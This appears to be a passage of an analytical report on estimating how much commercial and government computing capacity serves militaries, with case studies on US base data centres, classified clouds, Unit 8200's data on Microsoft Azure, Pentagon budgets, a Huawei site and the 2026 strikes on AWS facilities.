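The sizes and costs come from Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*, which took the costs from the Financial Times. The figure for Fort Bliss probably covers only a first phase, because Meta's 1-gigawatt data centre in the same area is a $10 billion project. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Army wanted about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by the end of 2027. By 2029 the site would need 3 gigawatts of electricity, slightly more than the local utility can now generate for all its customers.

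After the March announcement, an Army spokesman told CoStar that the talks were still going on. By December, In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* described the Fort Bliss land as leased to Carlyle.

### What a building inside the fence reveals

Outsiders know what GovCloud is for but not where its buildings are. The Fort Bliss site has a known location, near the junction of Loop 375 and Montana Avenue in El Paso, but outsiders don't know how much of its computing will be military. The Texas Tribune reported that Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business and the military would have "a more secure portion".

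An observer could watch the construction and estimate the power plant's output, but this would give a figure only for the whole site. If the site used 3 gigawatts, a 5% share would give the Army 150 megawatts, and a 30% share would give it 900. Satellite pictures might show the difference if the Army had its own building with its own guards, but not if the secure portion were a set of rooms or if the Army also rented ordinary capacity in the rest of the site.

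The rent is only weak evidence of how much computing the Army uses. Desert land is cheap compared with AI chips, so a very small share of the computing might cover the legal minimum. The Army could also take part of the rent as electricity and buy more computing later under a separate contract.

The Air Force is also offering land, but its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says the data centres proposed for five of its bases "will primarily support commercial use". The Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own, and an Air Force office that wanted capacity would have to negotiate a separate agreement. Yet *Commercial Data Center RFI*, a 2025 request to industry about one of the five bases, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, asked for part of a data centre to process the government's own data. An observer who found only one of these documents could easily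 reach the wrong conclusion about the base.

The Air Force wants to redraw base perimeters where it can, so that data centre workers don't have to pass through military security. The data centres would then stand on military land but outside the guarded area. At Fort Bliss, by contrast, the commanding general told reporters that the military has to protect its servers, and that this is a good reason to build on bases.

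Protection was unsettled even at the Fort Bliss data center. Escobar (2026), the congresswoman for El Paso, complained in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* that the site was right beside the base's fence line and close to homes. Army representatives had indicated that they had not yet finished their anti-terrorism and force protection assessments. Light protection is therefore poor evidence that the work inside a data center is civilian.

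In November 2026 the Army invited data center proposals for nine bases. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg had been in the January offer, and the other seven were new: Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff Arsenal, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, and the Blue Grass, Tooele and Sierra depots. Cook (2026) reported in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and that companies had until 18 January 2027 to apply.

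This time the Army seems mainly interested in power. Wilkins (2026) reports in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that it will consider a power plant on its own, but that any data centre must come with a power plant. If the grid fails, the leased site must restore power within an hour and keep it going for at least 14 days. In return, the Army wants a more resilient energy supply for its bases, according to Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026). The Army may end up buying the electricity but not the computing.

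| Offer | Payment sought | Military use of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Army, Fort Bliss and Dugway | Preferably in kind, which may include computing | A dedicated portion of unknown size |
| Air Force, five bases | Cash or in kind | Neither required nor guaranteed |
| Army, nine bases | A more resilient energy supply | Unclear |

An observer could conclude from the building alone that the armed services own the land, but nothing more. Counting every such data centre as military could overstate military computing by several gigawatts, but excluding them all would miss the Army's portion at Fort Bliss. The lease would help a great deal, especially its terms on payment in kind, but the observer would also need any contracts the Army signed later.

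### Classified clouds for companies

Weapons makers also need computers for classified work, and since June 2026 they have been able to rent them through AWS's Secret cloud for industry instead of building their own secure computer rooms. At about the same time, Konkel reported, AWS announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies. An agency can use these credits like vouchers, so it may do more computing than one would estimate from its spending.

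The National Nuclear Security Administration's cloud on AWS holds Restricted Data, the legal category for information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. According to NNSA, it was the first cloud environment authorized for Secret Restricted Data across the agency. It connects the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites, and the organisations that design and produce weapons can use the same tools there. They use it for product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analysis. The agency will also use it for the Genesis Mission, a national programme that applies AI to scientific research, so some of the work in this classified cloud may not be weapons work.

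CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest AI companies, is entering the same market. In July 2026 it announced a plan with Leidos, the contractor that also runs the Air Force's Cloud One. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) explains that CoreWeave will put its AI platform inside sealed facilities that the government has accredited for classified intelligence. Leidos will handle the accreditation, the secure architecture and the links to customers' missions. The intended customers are intelligence agencies and the Defense Department.

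Constantin said this business is limited by clearance rather than by chips. If that's right, CoreWeave could supply the hardware quickly once it had an accredited hall to put it in. An outsider who knew CoreWeave only as a supplier to AI companies would have no reason to look for intelligence work on its machines.

It is less obvious whether a contractor's design work counts as military use. Suppose an aircraft company simulates the airflow over a new bomber in AWS's Secret cloud. The company pays the bill, and no military personnel log in. If Air Force engineers ran the same simulation on an Air Force account, it would clearly count as military computing. A definition based on who holds the account would miss the contractor's simulation, and governments could easily get around any limit on military computing by handing the work to contractors.

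A definition based on purpose is fairer but harder to apply. The company may use the same software for military work and for an airliner, and some of its research may not have a military customer yet. A workable compromise would be to count as military whatever a company does under a contract for a defence ministry or a nuclear weapons agency, regardless of who pays for the cloud. Most work in a classified cloud for industry would probably count under this rule.

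The rule would be much harder to apply in GovCloud, where contractors also do unclassified work. AWS knows which company holds an account, but it may not know which of the company's projects is running. An inspector would have to match the cloud bills with the contractor's project records.

### Unit 8200 in an ordinary Microsoft region

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. It previously used its own servers to store the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. Under Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, it set out to keep the calls of millions of people in the West Bank and Gaza. Lawfare recounted that, according to intelligence sources, the unit decided its own infrastructure couldn't "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls".

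In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Nadella supported the development of a customized, segregated area within Azure, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Microsoft says Nadella was in the meeting for only ten minutes. By early 2022, engineers from the company and the unit were in daily contact. They built extra security layers for the unit, Israel National News reported, and some of the Microsoft employees had served in it.

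People on the project talked about storing "a million calls an hour". The unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including Secret and Top Secret material. By July 2025, about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The Journal put the Irish share at about 1%.

The reporters compared this to 200 million hours of audio, which works out to about 58 megabytes an hour. That is typical of a music file, and phone calls can take up much less space, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but isn't a count of recordings. It's also unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

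Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the unit's archive had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Unit 8200 was placing some of its most sensitive files under Dutch and Irish jurisdiction, and the American rule on location would not normally allow this kind of arrangement. Officials in Israel's justice and finance ministries warned that lawsuits abroad might force a provider to hand over data if someone suspected that it was being used to violate human rights. One source said the move cost significantly more than buying servers would have. The unit went ahead anyway, apparently because Microsoft could offer nearly unlimited storage.

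Microsoft said the unit had been interested in security for data in "our Azure public cloud offering", and that the company also gives specific protections to retailers, banks and governments. That fits the reporters' account of a segregated area, since a customer can have its own protected section of an ordinary region. A passer-by could not have known from looking at the Dutch data centres that one of the customers was a foreign intelligence unit.

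### What Microsoft could see and what it cut off

The reporters relied on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained. They published the story in August 2025 in the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

Microsoft had already commissioned one outside review of its Israeli business, after reports in January 2025 about the Israeli military's reliance on its technology. The company said the review had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

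Reason (2025) reported that after the August story, Microsoft confirmed that Unit 8200 was a customer but said it had "no information" about the data the unit stored. A spokesperson said the company had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls, even through the outside review. The spokesperson said the company believed it was helping to protect Israel from cyberattacks.

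It's plausible that Microsoft hadn't read the files. Cloud providers normally promise not to, and customers can hold their own encryption keys. If the outside reviewers couldn't read them either, they had little chance of finding evidence of what the unit did with them, so their result shouldn't have reassured anyone much.

It's harder to believe that nobody at the company had guessed. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of storage space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported concerns that Microsoft staff in Israel had concealed major details from senior management. If they had, senior management could have sincerely believed the company's statement about what it knew, even if the statement was wrong about the staff who did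 the work.

In September 2025 Microsoft blocked Israel's defence ministry from some Azure services, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Microsoft blocks access to cloud services for Israel's Intelligence Unit 8200*. These included cloud storage that Unit 8200 had used for surveillance, but Amnesty International noted that Microsoft confirmed it still supplied the ministry with other products, some for security and military purposes.

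Microsoft could have checked part of the story against its billing records before reporters contacted it, but it couldn't have learned from a large storage bill whose voices were on the recordings.

The Israeli military went further than Microsoft in its denials. After publication, it said that Microsoft was not working, and had never worked, with it on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's decision a few weeks later to cut off storage.

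The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later took the matter to Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are there. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the council alleged that the processing had facilitated war crimes and that Microsoft had obscured evidence of it. A regulator may be able to demand records that journalists and foreign inspectors cannot.

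### AI models on shared machines

A military that uses a commercial AI model through a cloud may leave even less to find than one that stores recordings, since recordings persist. The user sends a request, and the provider's chips run the model and return the answer. The customer doesn't need its own server, and the same chips can process requests from many customers at once, so a planner's question about fuel supplies might run on the same chip as a student's homework question.

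There is little public information about military computing outside the dedicated regions. +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft's cloud and AI sales to the Israeli military rose steeply during the Gaza war, and that the army also stored data on AWS. Sales figures don't show which models the army used or what it used them for. In the United States, GenAI.mil is publicly known to run on Google's commercial cloud, but outsiders can't tell which chips process its users' requests.

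Providers may not be able to separate military work from civilian work even if they want to. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by four lawyers who advise technology companies, recommends labelling military workloads or sending them through separate infrastructure, but concedes that full separation may not be feasible for many companies at present. When a government buys an ordinary commercial product, separating its work may be practical only at the level of the end user.

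Labeling military work would be cheaper than housing it in a separate building, and would let a provider add up how much of its computing goes to military use. But the labels would depend on customers describing their work honestly, and a military unit that wanted to hide a project could buy the service through an ordinary company.

### Why leaks revealed more than disclosure

By August 2025, the people involved in the Unit 8200 case knew quite different things:

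| Question | Unit 8200 | Microsoft | Reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the customer? | Knew | Knew | Learned it from sources and documents |
| Where was the data, and how much was there? | Presumably knew | Had records | Had figures for the Israeli military as a whole |
| What was in the files? | Knew | Denied knowing; a source said local executives could guess | Learned it from intelligence sources |
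| What did the military do with them? | Knew | Denied knowing | Had accounts from a few insiders |

The Israeli military unit knew the most and had strong reasons for secrecy. Microsoft could have published the amount of Israeli military data it held in each country without reading any of it. But doing so would have exposed a customer from which it expected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and other military customers would have noticed. No rule seems to have required Microsoft to publish anything.

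The reporters had access to people on both sides. Microsoft's documents showed where the files were stored and how much data there was, and intelligence officers explained what the files were for. The documents alone would have shown only a large storage customer, and Microsoft could have denied the anonymous officers' claims if the reporters had not had documents to support them.

Leaks are still a poor way to monitor military computing. This one came more than three years after the project began, and Microsoft's digital escorts went unreported for nearly a decade. The figures cover a single month, and even with the documents, the reporters couldn't work out Unit 8200's share of the data. Leaks also depend on an insider objecting strongly enough to take the risk. A military logistics system of the same size, in the same Dutch data centres, might never have prompted anyone to contact a journalist.

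## Estimating how much computing capacity serves a military

A leak like the one about Unit 8200 can expose one customer, but outsiders still have to estimate the total computing capacity that serves a military. They usually start with company announcements, then read budgets and contracts, then building permits, then satellite images, and finally compare the result with chip sales. They can measure a data centre's size fairly well this way, but they learn much less about who uses it.

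Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, counts only AI chips as "compute" in the *Methodology* for its data centre database. An ordinary military database, such as the Navy's parts system, therefore wouldn't show up in these figures even if Epoch had found the building that housed it.

### Announcements, budgets and permits

Company announcements usually give a sum of money or an amount of electrical power. These figures can be quite good when they describe machines the company already uses. For example, OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this figure into a number of chips.

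OpenAI's power figure could refer to IT power, which is the peak draw of the servers and network equipment, or to facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably meant IT power. If it meant facility power, the IT figure would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Announcements of future sites are less reliable because companies change their plans. Companies also choose their own categories, and "government customers" can include a health agency as well as an army.

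Budgets and contracts show how much money an office has requested, may spend or has agreed to pay. Estimating computing capacity from these sums requires a price per chip or per gigawatt, and one budget line may also cover buildings, software and staff. Unlike the other methods, these records often identify a military buyer, but they may omit where the machines will be, and officials can classify the details. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and gives almost no public explanation of what the money would buy.

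Permit applications show what a company intends to build. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and in the United States these normally need an air quality permit because they pollute. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often the address, the facility's owner and the number of planned buildings. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity is a rough guide to its peak power. This method is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, some of which have much less backup than they would need to run fully. Some local governments don't put their permits online. Permits also need not list the tenants, since a generator pollutes the same amount whoever rents the servers.

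### Reading a data centre from above

A modern AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and usually an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. It then calculates power in two steps:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment
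- Facility power = IT power × 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or × 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence

At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, so the two methods agreed to within about 1 percent.

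Manufacturers' specifications suggest that cooling capacity could be twice or half what Epoch's model predicts. Epoch reports much smaller errors in practice and expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it adjusted the model to fit some of the cases it used as checks, so the error at an unfamiliar site may be larger. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can also make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

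Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover the standard AWS building because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. If AWS uses this design for its government regions, the method will work poorly for one of the main suppliers of military computing. Epoch would need permits, company statements or chip counts instead.

The work can also be hard for others to repeat. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images in its public methods, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

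Even an accurate estimate of a site's size may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page gives the site 237 megawatts of IT power and names Google as the owner of the chips. It lists the user as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but marks this as "speculative". If researchers can't be sure which part of Google uses a Google building, they are unlikely to be able to identify a military among Google's cloud customers.

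### What chip sales add

Analysts can estimate total computing capacity from chip sales without locating every data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their rated performance. Not all of these were running by then. If chips take three months to install after a sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and if they take six months, about 12 million were.

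Customs records can narrow down which country chips are in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page includes an estimate of where chips are, based on trade and domestic production data. But sales figures list a chip sold to Amazon under Amazon's name, in the country where Amazon installs it, and don't show whether a military later rents it.

Comparing the total with known sites also shows how much capacity is unaccounted for. In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its data centre database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a likely range of 30% to 79%. The database misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and such a site could still hold a substantial military system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier dataset of 500 systems, collected from public sources, and estimates that it captured only 10% to 20% of existing capacity.

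In that dataset, companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the public sector's share fell below 20%. These shares measure ownership, so they don't show how much AI computing governments use. Computing that a defence ministry rents from Amazon, for example, counts towards the companies' share. Pilz and colleagues also warn that a system's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it, because many systems are available remotely.

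### Whose use Epoch has estimated

Epoch AI has tried to identify who uses AI chips as well as who owns them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, but no militaries.

Even for a company as well known as Google, it is hard to estimate how much computing capacity serves a particular group. Epoch estimates DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly because it isn't clear how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other work. Estimating a military's share of a cloud region is the same kind of problem, but a military has more reason to keep the answer secret.

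The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch doesn't break down the rest by user. Military use could be in that remainder, but the five developers' figures may also include some of it. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic includes chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. If an army used one of those models through AWS, the chips would probably count as Anthropic's.

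### How many chips 1.3 gigawatts could power

The AWS announcement of November 2025 is a good test of these methods because it gives figures for both spending and power capacity for government customers. Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of "AI and supercomputing capacity" to its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. MeriTalk reported that Amazon planned to break ground in 2026 but gave no locations or detailed construction schedule, so satellite analysts have no particular place to look. The 1.3 gigawatts are planned additions and don't include the machines these regions already had.

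The number of chips can be estimated by dividing the total power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. Epoch AI gives 2,090 watts for one processor in Nvidia's GB200 system, 1,453 for an older H100, and about 871 for Amazon's Trainium2. At the GB200 figure, 1.3 billion watts would power about 620,000 chips.

| If every chip were a | Chips, if 1.3 GW is IT power | Chips, if 1.3 GW is facility power | H100-equivalents, if IT power |
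|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 620,000 | 520,000 | 1.6 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 890,000 | 750,000 | 0.9 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 1.0 million |

The facility column assumes that the whole site draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment, Epoch's usual figure for a company like Amazon.

A rough check supports the GB200 figure. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack with 72 of these processors uses over 100 kilowatts, or at least about 1,400 watts per processor, excluding equipment outside the rack. Confusion over the name can cause a bigger error than the power estimate, because Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a unit that contains two processors. Someone who counted those units would get half as many.

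The number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The Trainium2 version has more than twice as many chips as the GB200 version but much less total performance. Amazon says it will offer both Trainium and Nvidia chips, so the real mix is probably in between. Newer chips will probably do more work per watt by the time the buildings open, so the H100-equivalents in the table may be too low. They could instead be too high if some of the power goes to ordinary processors for scientific simulation.

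The planned government capacity is slightly larger than Amazon's entire fleet of Trainium2 chips as of early 2026. That fleet had 1.4 million chips and drew about 1.2 gigawatts, by Epoch's estimate.

### How much of it could be military

Amazon doesn't publish a split between military and civilian customers, so the military share could be anywhere from zero to 1.3 gigawatts, though neither extreme is plausible. Amazon mentions defence and intelligence workflows that process satellite images and sensor data, and two of the three groups of regions are for classified work. But it also mentions drug discovery, healthcare and energy research. Amazon says that AWS serves more than 11,000 government agencies, but this doesn't help estimate the split because it counts every agency equally, regardless of how much computing each one uses.

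A range of 10% to 90% seems reasonable, though it is a judgement and not a measurement.

| Military share | Power | If all chips were GB200s | If all chips were Trainium2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 MW | 62,000 | 150,000 |
| 50% | 650 MW | 310,000 | 750,000 |
| 90% | 1,170 MW | 560,000 | 1.3 million |

The highest share is nine times the lowest, but the choice of chip changes total performance by a factor of less than two, and the choice between IT and facility power changes it by a factor of 1.2. Amazon could therefore narrow the final range greatly by publishing a single percentage, whereas better satellite images would hardly help.

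Amazon would also have to define "military". The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department and the CIA is not, but both are intelligence agencies that might use the Top Secret regions. Amazon's answer could therefore depend on whether it counts the CIA as military. Contractors and the nuclear weapons agency raise the same difficulty.

The military share of capacity could also change from month to month in regions that both military and civilian agencies use. "Half of the capacity is military" could mean that the military reserves half, uses half on average, or uses half at its busiest moment. Anyone comparing two countries' figures would need to know which of these measures each country had reported.

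### Checking the scale against the Pentagon's own plans

The Pentagon's budget request is another way to check whether hundreds of megawatts is a sensible scale. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) describes new data centres at several sites and the first chips and supercomputers to go in them. The buildings would be hardened and accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, secure spaces for intelligence material.

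The budget justification doesn't give megawatts or a number of chips, so this estimate uses the price implied by AWS's plan, which is $50 billion ÷ 1.3 gigawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy about 0.77 gigawatts, enough for roughly 370,000 GB200 processors.

Epoch AI's cost model uses the same $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The match suggests that Amazon probably meant IT power, but the evidence is weak because Amazon promised "up to" $50 billion and secure government buildings may cost more than the commercial ones in Epoch's model.

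Several things could make the 0.77 gigawatts wrong:

- **Secure construction.** Epoch assigns $26 billion of each gigawatt's cost to servers and networks and $12 billion to construction and land. If hardened buildings doubled the second part, a gigawatt would cost $50 billion and the money would buy only 0.59.
- **The "initial fleet".** The Pentagon may build large halls and fill only part of them at first. The buildings could then support more power than the first chips use.
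- **Timing.** Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the wider AI request as a multi-year investment, so the capacity might not appear in a single year. Chip prices could change in the meantime.
- **Other users.** A Pentagon official said the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Even a data centre that the Pentagon owns may therefore do civilian work.

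The result makes a military share of several hundred megawatts in AWS's regions look plausible, because the Pentagon wants capacity on that scale of its own. It doesn't show the actual share, because the Pentagon might want its own data centres because it expects to rent less from AWS, or it might want them in addition to the capacity it rents.

The two estimates add up to between 0.13 gigawatts, assuming a 10% military share at AWS and no military use of the AI Arsenal, and about 1.9 gigawatts, assuming a 90% share and military use of the whole Arsenal. This range excludes existing machines, data centres on Army land, and everything at Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

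### Why reports gave three different totals

News reports put the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure at $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion or $46 billion. All three figures are in the budget documents. The largest is the sum of three lines under the heading "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure".

| Part of the request | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement by the Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion | The AI Arsenal: secure data centres, chips and supercomputers |
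| Operations and maintenance at DISA | $12.3 billion | Stronger facilities, advanced cooling, better secure rooms |
| Procurement by DISA | $4.2 billion | Modular data centres, rack power, cabling, encryption devices |
| Total | $46.0 billion | |

VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem* reported all three parts and is the source for the purposes of the two DISA lines. Defence Blog, a military news site, covered only the smallest line, and DefenseScoop covered only the AI Arsenal. Adding the three headline figures together would count $33.7 billion twice.

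Two smaller differences can also be explained. The Office of the Secretary's line shows $30.5 billion in requested mandatory funding because it includes $1 billion for an unrelated investment fund. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* gives $12.4 billion for DISA's operations, probably because DISA also requested $85 million to repair facilities in poor condition.

The capacity estimate depends on which spending is counted. Dividing the full $46 billion by AWS's price per gigawatt gives 1.2 gigawatts, but this treats maintenance money as if it all went to new data centres. Counting only the two procurement lines gives about 0.88 gigawatts.

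The word "sovereign" is also a little misleading. The Department of War emphasises government-owned infrastructure, but the $46 billion would pay for some capacity that contractors own and run. If AWS were one of those contractors, the same machines could appear in both the AWS and Pentagon estimates. The request also covers regional centres abroad and computers in containers near the fighting, so a search of large American data centres would miss some of this capacity.

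In April 2026, the Pentagon requested the whole $46 billion for the AI Arsenal as mandatory funding through reconciliation, a special budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. It requested no ordinary, discretionary funding for the project, so Congress could approve the annual defence budget exactly as requested without funding it. By July 2026, Congress had enacted none of the $46 billion and, according to Federal Budget IQ, still had no reconciliation bill for this money to consider. The 0.77 gigawatts should count as existing military computing only if Congress has since funded them and they have been built.

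### What a contract ceiling says about use

The Pentagon's joint cloud contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, and DISA has proposed a ceiling of $21.6 billion for its successor. A ceiling is the most that customers may order, but they can order much less, and an order can cover storage, software or support as well as computing.

If customers spent the whole $9 billion evenly over the five and a half years from December 2022 to June 2028, they would spend about $1.6 billion a year. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic in 2024 uses a rental price of about $1.95 an hour for one H100-equivalent, so $1.6 billion could rent about 96,000 of them all year, drawing roughly 140 megawatts. The actual number is probably lower, because military offices also run databases and websites and probably pay more than a huge AI company does. It would be zero if they spent nothing on AI chips.

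Spending up to the new ceiling would average $2.16 billion a year over the ten-year ordering period, about a third more than under the old ceiling, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that use will more than double. Some of that spending may be civilian, and military offices can also buy cloud services through other contracts, which the ceiling doesn't cover.

Bills would be much better evidence than contract ceilings, particularly if they listed chip types and hours. It isn't clear that the Pentagon has compiled its bills that way, and public audits don't seem to give a department-wide total for cloud capacity in use. In its 2027 request, the Pentagon described its current approach to AI chips as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters that offices buy as needs arise. DISA's register of cloud services can help find accounts but doesn't show how many chips they use.

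Even the Pentagon may have to collect records from many offices and several companies to work out how much computing capacity serves the US military. A foreign government that asked for the figure and received no answer couldn't easily tell whether the United States was hiding it or hadn't calculated it.

### A Chinese site with an owner but no known user

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has an AI data centre in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That capacity is about 7% of that of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

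Epoch tracked the site building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, with an estimated 42 megawatts. A second was running by May 2026 and a third by August, when the total reached 170 megawatts.

Epoch used coloured smears in satellite images as evidence that the cooling towers were running. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave these smears. Epoch also looked for water vapour above the towers, cars outside the buildings and cranes still on site. For another building, it relied on a local government announcement about completion paperwork and allowed three more months for workers to install the servers.

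The number of chips is less certain than the existence of the buildings. Epoch believes the buildings contain Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, based partly on which chips were available at the time. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the wider Horinger area. The $6.4 billion cost estimate adds little independent information about China, because Epoch derives it from the same $38 billion per gigawatt it uses elsewhere.

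The page lists Huawei as the owner of the chips but doesn't list a user. Huawei could use the machines for its own research, rent them to other companies, serve government agencies or do all of these. China's military, the People's Liberation Army, could be using none of the site or a large part of it, and the cooling fans would run the same way in either case. One of the three construction zones lacks the cooling typical of AI work, so Epoch doesn't count any computing there, though the zone might still be suitable for a military records system.

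The estimate is still useful as an upper limit. Even if the Chinese military used every AI chip Epoch counted in Horinger, it would have about 81,000 H100-equivalents there, give or take the errors in the method. But the estimate doesn't cover the military's use of other Chinese sites, or of foreign ones it could rent through an ordinary company.

The other methods don't show how much capacity serves a military either. Epoch can estimate how many chips China makes and imports, but it can attribute them only to a country or an owner, not to military or civilian use. Permits are harder to find in some countries than in others. Pilz and colleagues put China's share of AI supercomputer performance at about 15% in early 2025 and thought Chinese owners might have become more secretive about their systems.

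Military contracts with commercial cloud companies would be the most direct evidence, but little is publicly known about how much computing the Chinese military rents this way. A published purchase notice could show that a particular unit had hired a particular company, and would probably give a price or describe the service, but the unit could use far more or less computing than the notice suggested. Secret purchases and purchases through a contractor might not appear at all. A count of notices would therefore show that the military uses some commercial computing, but would not give a reliable estimate of how much.

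ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require sellers of computing to identify their customers. It also expresses hope that the government already has a credible secret estimate. Such a scheme would reach only companies that American law can compel, and Huawei is unlikely to disclose to the US government who rents its servers in Inner Mongolia.

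## Judging whether a data centre is a lawful military target

Outsiders can often measure a data centre without learning who uses it. In a war this puts civilians at risk, because the lawfulness of striking a building depends largely on whether it serves the enemy's military. The question was mostly theoretical for commercial clouds until March 2026, when Iran attacked AWS data centres in the Gulf.

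### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at targets in neighbouring states. On 1 March, its Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. In *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis for Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write that it was unclear whether Iran had narrowly missed the Bahrain site or was aiming at something else.

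At first AWS said only that "objects" had struck one site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time and started a fire, 404 Media reported. That was 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates, so accounts that put the strike before dawn, including RUSI's, have probably misread the time zone. The next day AWS attributed the damage to drones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

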